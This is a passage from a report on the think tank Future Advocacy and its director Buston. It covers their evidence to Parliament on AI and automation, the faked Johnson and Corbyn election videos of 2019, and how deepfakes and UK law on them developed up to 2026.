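Future Advocacy had also sent the committee a submission, published in UK Parliament's *Written evidence volume* (2018). The committee drew on it in its final report, the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018). Future Advocacy pointed out that income tax and National Insurance together made up almost 60% of tax revenue. It said a robot tax might replace some of the revenue lost to automation, but needed more work to ensure that it did not hinder innovation. This again falls short of the outright support that Tech Monitor had reported.

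Other examples in the submission were weaker evidence than they seem. It cited the consultancy Accenture, which had automated 17,000 jobs without anyone losing their employment, a result that a senior executive there credited to retraining. But a large consultancy has many more posts to move people into than a small haulage firm does. Susskind told the committee in his own submission that redundant truck drivers would rarely have the background to become software engineers. Future Advocacy also warned that planned trials of semi-automated lorry convoys posed a risk to the 2.2 million people in haulage and logistics, but that figure covers the whole industry, not only its drivers.

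The oral session included little about regulation. Future Advocacy dealt with it in *Ethical, Social, and Political challenges of artificial intelligence in health*, a report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. A University of Edinburgh record of contributions dates the report to April 2018. Buston, Matthew Fenech and a colleague interviewed clinicians, technologists and ethicists, held focus groups with patients, and arrived at ten sets of questions. Those on regulation covered what duty of care developers owe when their algorithm is meant for medicine, how health authorities should relate to any future AI regulator, and what rules would suit a system that keeps learning after its release. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare and research*, a Nuffield Council on Bioethics briefing note, listed the report next to the one from the Lords.

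They also commissioned a survey, in which 45% of British adults agreed that AI should help diagnose disease. Only 17% wanted it to take on other tasks of doctors and nurses, such as breaking bad news, and 63% were opposed.

A list of questions commits nobody to very much. Fenech and Buston (2020), in *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, went further. Fenech wrote this article, by which time he worked for a company developing medical AI, and Buston reviewed and approved it. They argued that:

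- developers and health services should always tell patients when an algorithm supports or makes a decision, and regulators should enforce this strictly;
- the depth of explanation should depend on the risk and on who is affected, with no blanket demand that every system be fully explainable;
- the clinician should normally be liable while AI only assists, but more of the liability should pass to the manufacturer as the system becomes more autonomous.

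The first of these is tougher than the Lords' recommendation. The committee wanted industry to set up voluntary ways to tell consumers when AI was making significant decisions about them, even though it described an earlier voluntary scheme for online advertising as "largely ineffective". Fenech and Buston's proposal was better, because companies with something to hide are the least likely to join a voluntary scheme.

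The article's position on consent is more complicated than the one Buston had given the peers. Researchers often find uses for medical data that nobody imagined when it was collected. One algorithm, for example, had learned to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Limiting consent to a single named purpose would rule out much of this research, so Fenech and Buston considered broader forms of consent, including opt-outs, provided that patients continued to trust the system. They also warned that the effectiveness of data protection law depends on its enforcement.

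The article mentions in passing that there was "no sign" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. This remark described the technology of the time and does not show whether either man thought such a system would be dangerous.

### What the committee and the government took up

The committee's report, published on 16 April 2018, cited Buston or Future Advocacy on employment, retraining, education and inequality. It attributed the phrase "evidence light" to both Buston and Moore, though only Moore had used it. It also credited Buston with the view that most of London might fare well, but did not mention that the seat he had named as the most exposed was in west London.

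Buston's influence on the committee is clearest on regional inequality. The committee called the risk "very real", cited him on how it varied by region and told the government to set out how it would respond. It wanted the Social Mobility Commission, an official advisory body, to cover automation in its annual report. It also called for continuing analysis of how AI was developing in Britain, much as he had asked. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* and several other witnesses had also raised inequality.

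He had less success elsewhere. The committee cited Future Advocacy among the supporters of basic income trials and Buston among those who thought that work gave people a purpose, but it was "not yet convinced" that basic income was the answer. In its conclusions on education, it did not recommend a White Paper, but it warned against expanding computing at the expense of the arts and humanities, which is close to his point about creativity. It also asked for social and ethical questions to be restored to the computing curriculum, an issue he had not raised.

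Some government policies matched Buston's requests but did not result from them. The Budget of 22 November 2017, eight days after the session, announced a National Retraining Scheme with an initial £64 million, £84 million to train 8,000 computer science teachers, and measures to bring more girls into science and mathematics. Ministers must have settled these plans before he spoke. Susskind wanted a minister for AI with a cross-government role. Viscount Camrose became minister for AI and intellectual property in 2023, but he was in the technology department and did not have that wider role.

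Britain has made little progress since then on sharing the gains from AI. The government folded the National Retraining Scheme into a wider skills fund in 2020. The Scottish basic income pilots, which the House of Lords committee had said it would watch with interest, never got past the design stage. Civil servants had estimated that a national scheme would cost £12.3 billion. As of late 2026, Britain has neither a universal basic income nor a robot tax.

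## The faked Johnson and Corbyn election videos of 2019

On 12 November 2019, a month before the general election, Future Advocacy posted two short videos on Twitter. In one, Boris Johnson, the Conservative prime minister, appears to rise above the country's divisions over Brexit and endorse Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, as his successor. "Only he, not I, can make Britain great again," he adds. In the other, Corbyn urges Labour members and supporters to back Johnson.

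Neither man had said any of this. Both clips were deepfakes, meaning video or audio altered or generated with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. At the end of the clips, the fake Johnson says he is "a deepfake to be precise", and Coda Story's *Deepfake videos of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn emerge* quotes the fake Corbyn as saying he may be "one of the thousands of deepfakes on the internet".

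### How the team made them

Future Advocacy worked with Bill Posters, a British artist who had released a fake video of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in June 2019. The Israeli company Canny AI gave technical help, and the impressionist Darren Altman provided the voices. According to The Big Issue's *Forget fake news*, the project took six months, including two spent on the faces. The BBC journalist Catrin Nye followed the team for the final four weeks, and the Victoria Derbyshire programme broadcast her film on the morning of the release.

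Posters called the technique video dialogue replacement. The team took real footage of each politician, wrote a new script and recorded someone imitating his voice as they read it. Deep learning software then redrew the face from the nose to the chin so that the lips matched the recording.

The voices were the weakest part of the videos, especially Corbyn's. Areeq Chowdhury, who headed Future Advocacy's think tank side, told The Big Issue that the slow work had given him "a bit of hope". As long as a convincing fake needed a human impressionist, few people could make one, and he thought this would remain true for at least a few years. His estimate was fair, but cheap voice-cloning software has since removed that barrier.

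### What the makers asked for

Bill Posters' press release *‘Deep Fakes’ of UK Politicians Call for Policies to Combat Misinformation* (2019) includes statements from Chowdhury and Posters, who wanted rather different things.

Chowdhury complained that politicians had left online disinformation to the technology companies, when responsibility for protecting democracy lay "in the corridors of Westminster". He urged all parties to work together on updating the law to deal with deepfakes, fake news and "dark" political adverts, which only the people they target can see. Future Advocacy also invited the public to suggest policies. It set out four challenges, which Digital Trends (2019) listed as detecting deepfakes, dealing with people who dismiss real footage as fake, regulating effectively and limiting the damage. It didn't propose an offence or regulator to address them, and Chowdhury told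 interviewers more than once that he didn't know the answer.

Posters was more specific. He wanted Parliament to act on its own committee's inquiry into fake news and on the Information Commissioner's investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had used Facebook users' data to target political adverts. He also wanted the government to make Facebook and Google stop carrying political advertising, as Twitter had just done, and to impose a complete ban on "micro-targeted" advertising, which uses personal data to reach small groups. Vice's *Deepfake of Boris Johnson Wants to Warn You About Deepfakes* pointed out that some experts think bans on political adverts disadvantage new candidates.

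These demands were about advertising and data. Posters did not think politicians were likely to fake videos of their rivals. Dawson (2019), in *The artist behind the Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn deepfakes*, quoted him calling deepfakes "kind of redundant" while Facebook let politicians target voters with false adverts. For Posters, then, the videos were mainly a way to draw attention to a duller problem that he considered more urgent.

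### Buston's part

Buston ran the organisation that released the videos and presumably approved them, but there is no record of what he contributed. The press release does not mention him. The interviews in The Big Issue, Digital Trends, Coda Story, Vice and Dawson's article are with Chowdhury or Posters. Chowdhury and Buston are both named on the automation paper of February 2020, but that is no reason to attribute Chowdhury's remarks about deepfakes to Buston.

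Future Advocacy later claimed the videos as its own work in an advertisement for a training course, Ticket Tailor's *Using AI for full spectrum advocacy and campaigns* (2025), which boasts that "we broke the internet" with them and praises Buston as chief executive. The advertisement is company publicity and contains no statement by Buston, and the warnings of 2019 came from Chowdhury and Posters.

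### What critics said

The Canary (2019), a left-wing news website, objected that the clips were not deepfakes. It reserved that word for undetectable fakes with the person's real face and real voice, and called these clips "shallowfakes", a cruder kind of manipulation. It described the Corbyn voice as comical and warned that viewers might conclude they had little to worry about.

The argument that the clips weren't deepfakes is weak. Two months earlier, the UK government's *Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation* (2019) had included in the term videos in which software manipulates the features of someone's own face, which describes these clips well. The Canary's own examples of shallowfakes included a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone had simply slowed down to make her sound drunk. The worry about false reassurance is more serious. Chowdhury responded to it by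 asking Coda Story, "How good does it need to be before we start regulating it?" and said he didn't think it needed to be perfect. Richard Forno, an American cybersecurity researcher, told Digital Trends that the average person would probably believe the videos anyway.

Computer Weekly's *Deepfake it until you make it* made nearly the opposite complaint, that the stunt had added to the danger. The Telegraph had put the Corbyn clip on YouTube under a headline that began by saying he urged voters to back Johnson and called the video a deepfake only at the end. The video soon ranked fifth in search results for the two men's names. Viewers who stopped early would have missed the confession at the end of the clip, and anyone could have cut it off and reposted the rest. Vice asked Posters why he kept making deepfakes if they worried him. He replied that he wanted to subvert the technology, and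 would probably stop when elected officials passed adequate laws. His answer explains his motive but doesn't make the clip less risky. Still, faking an endorsement of a party's main opponent was a sensible choice, because few voters would have believed it for long.

Prospect's *It's not male politicians who edited "deepfake" videos target* (2019) made the best criticism, arguing that the videos drew attention to the wrong victims. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that tracked deepfakes, had found 14,678 online, almost double the previous year's number. Pornography made up 96%, and all of it targeted women. Most were actresses or musicians, but one was Noelle Martin, who had been an 18-year-old law student in Australia with no public profile. Martin Moore, who had written a book on digital threats to democracy, told Prospect that deepfakes were some way from being a real problem in elections.

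Neither maker disputed this. Posters told Dawson that "what we really need to be focussing on" was the exploitation of women's bodies, identity and privacy. He hoped that a video of the prime minister would push politicians into dealing with the rest. Chowdhury pointed out that pornographic deepfakes earned their makers money, which encouraged them to produce more, and suggested compensating victims. Both made these remarks in interviews, but the press release did not mention pornography.

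### Deepfakes in later elections

Chowdhury worried most that people would dismiss genuine footage as deepfakes. Donald Trump already dismissed unwelcome reports as fake news, and Chowdhury told The Big Issue it was "very easy to see a future" in which the same happened to real videos. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had called the advantage this gives dishonest people the "liar's dividend". It was already happening on a small scale. Daily Dot (2019) found people blaming deepfakes when verifiably real footage showed a politician they liked doing something embarrassing.

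The general election of July 2024 was the first in Britain after AI image, voice and video tools became widely available. Carter reports in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 confirmed cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes going viral during the campaign. Their colleague Sam Stockwell told MPs in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024. He explained in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that false statements by politicians and influencers far outnumbered AI fakes, and that people who watched the fakes often already agreed with them. Posters and Moore had expected much the same in 2019.

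Stockwell did find other harm. Some voters could no longer tell whether election material was authentic. Social media users accused one real candidate of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received abuse as a result. Chowdhury had feared something similar, but in this case strangers did the dismissing and the politician was the victim. People also made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom said they felt sick. Stockwell thought this might discourage women from standing, so Prospect's objection applied to elections too.

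The Turing Institute's finding covers one year, and Stockwell warned that local contests might be more vulnerable because fewer fact-checkers watch them. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, but she won easily. The same month, a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. It used the same trick as the 2019 videos but included no admission that it was fake.

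Before the British elections of May 2026, the Electoral Commission began a pilot scheme to detect fake audio and video of candidates. Demos, a think tank, then reported that 30% of people had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician (Lepper, *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*, 2026). The figure comes from a survey of 2,005 adults, described in Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026). In 2024, about a quarter of voters said they had seen or heard a deepfake (Eichler, 2026).

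These percentages are poor measures of deception. The 2026 figure covers any AI-generated image of a politician, including obvious jokes, and people cannot report fakes they mistook for real. The surveys do show that political deepfakes have become ordinary, as Chowdhury predicted when he told Coda Story that soon "everyone will be able to do this". There is much less support for the idea that deepfakes would decide elections.

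### What British law now covers

Parliament has done most about sexual deepfakes. Sharing them without consent became an offence in England and Wales in January 2024. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament had passed this provision, section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act, in summer 2025, but ministers were slow to bring it into force. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiggin, attributes their later speed to the scandal over people using Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to sexualise photographs.

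A person can be convicted for the request alone, even if no image results, according to DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for failing to deal with such images. DLA Piper thought the real test would be enforcing the law against anonymous users.

By mid-2026, Britain had no comparable law on political deepfakes. It has long been illegal to make false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct during an election, but a faked endorsement of a rival would probably not count because it is political rather than personal. The Elections Act 2022 requires online campaign material to carry an imprint identifying who is behind it, but, as Stockwell noted, campaigners need not disclose that they have altered the content with AI.

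The government's Representation of the People Bill, still before Parliament in June 2026, would extend the imprint rules and strengthen the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers. Chris Morris, who runs the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told MPs that the bill fell "significantly short of its original aims" (Full Fact, 2026). The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) recorded in January that the Commission had asked for a legal power to make platforms take down malicious fakes. In practice, the Commission could detect a fake, warn the candidate and the public, tell the police and ask the platform to remove it. That leaves the final decision with the companies, the arrangement Chowdhury objected to in 2019.

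### Future Advocacy and Buston after 2020

Future Advocacy continued as a campaigning agency with a wide range of clients. Price, a Toronto student who volunteered there for six weeks, wrote in *Project Report on Leadership Placement with Future Advocacy* (2024) that it had eight employees in London and Brussels, with Buston still as director. Their projects included a report for women's rights activists in the Sahel, a campaign for safe medicines in Africa, and work on EU rules against child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. The agency has since added an office in Berlin.

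PolitJobs, a recruitment site, lists the NHS, the Wellcome Trust, the World Wide Web Foundation and the Open Data Institute among Future Advocacy's research clients. None of them develops AI commercially, but the list does not show who, if anyone, paid for the election videos.

By 2024 the agency was also teaching other campaigners to use AI. Price, who had no previous experience of AI, wrote the part of its course on generating images and video. In May 2025 Future Advocacy offered a day of training in Brussels for 499 euros at the early-booking price, and promised to teach people to make "powerful, low-cost" videos, podcasts and briefings and to cover the ethics of doing so.

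Buston's best-documented work of these years is on food. An NFU profile, probably from 2022, describes his seven years with Jamie Oliver, so the job must have overlapped with all of Future Advocacy's AI reports. Oliver's Ad Enough campaign called for a 9pm watershed for junk food advertising on television, online, in the streets and on public transport, according to EASO's *#AdEnough*. Restrictions on television and paid online adverts took effect in January 2026, after years of pressure from Oliver, health charities and others.

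Buston also sat on the data ethics advisory board of Profusion, a data consultancy. The 2025 course advertisement calls him "a top UK AI influencer" and cites his appearances before parliamentary groups, but a search found no public statements by him on AI from 2023 to 2026.
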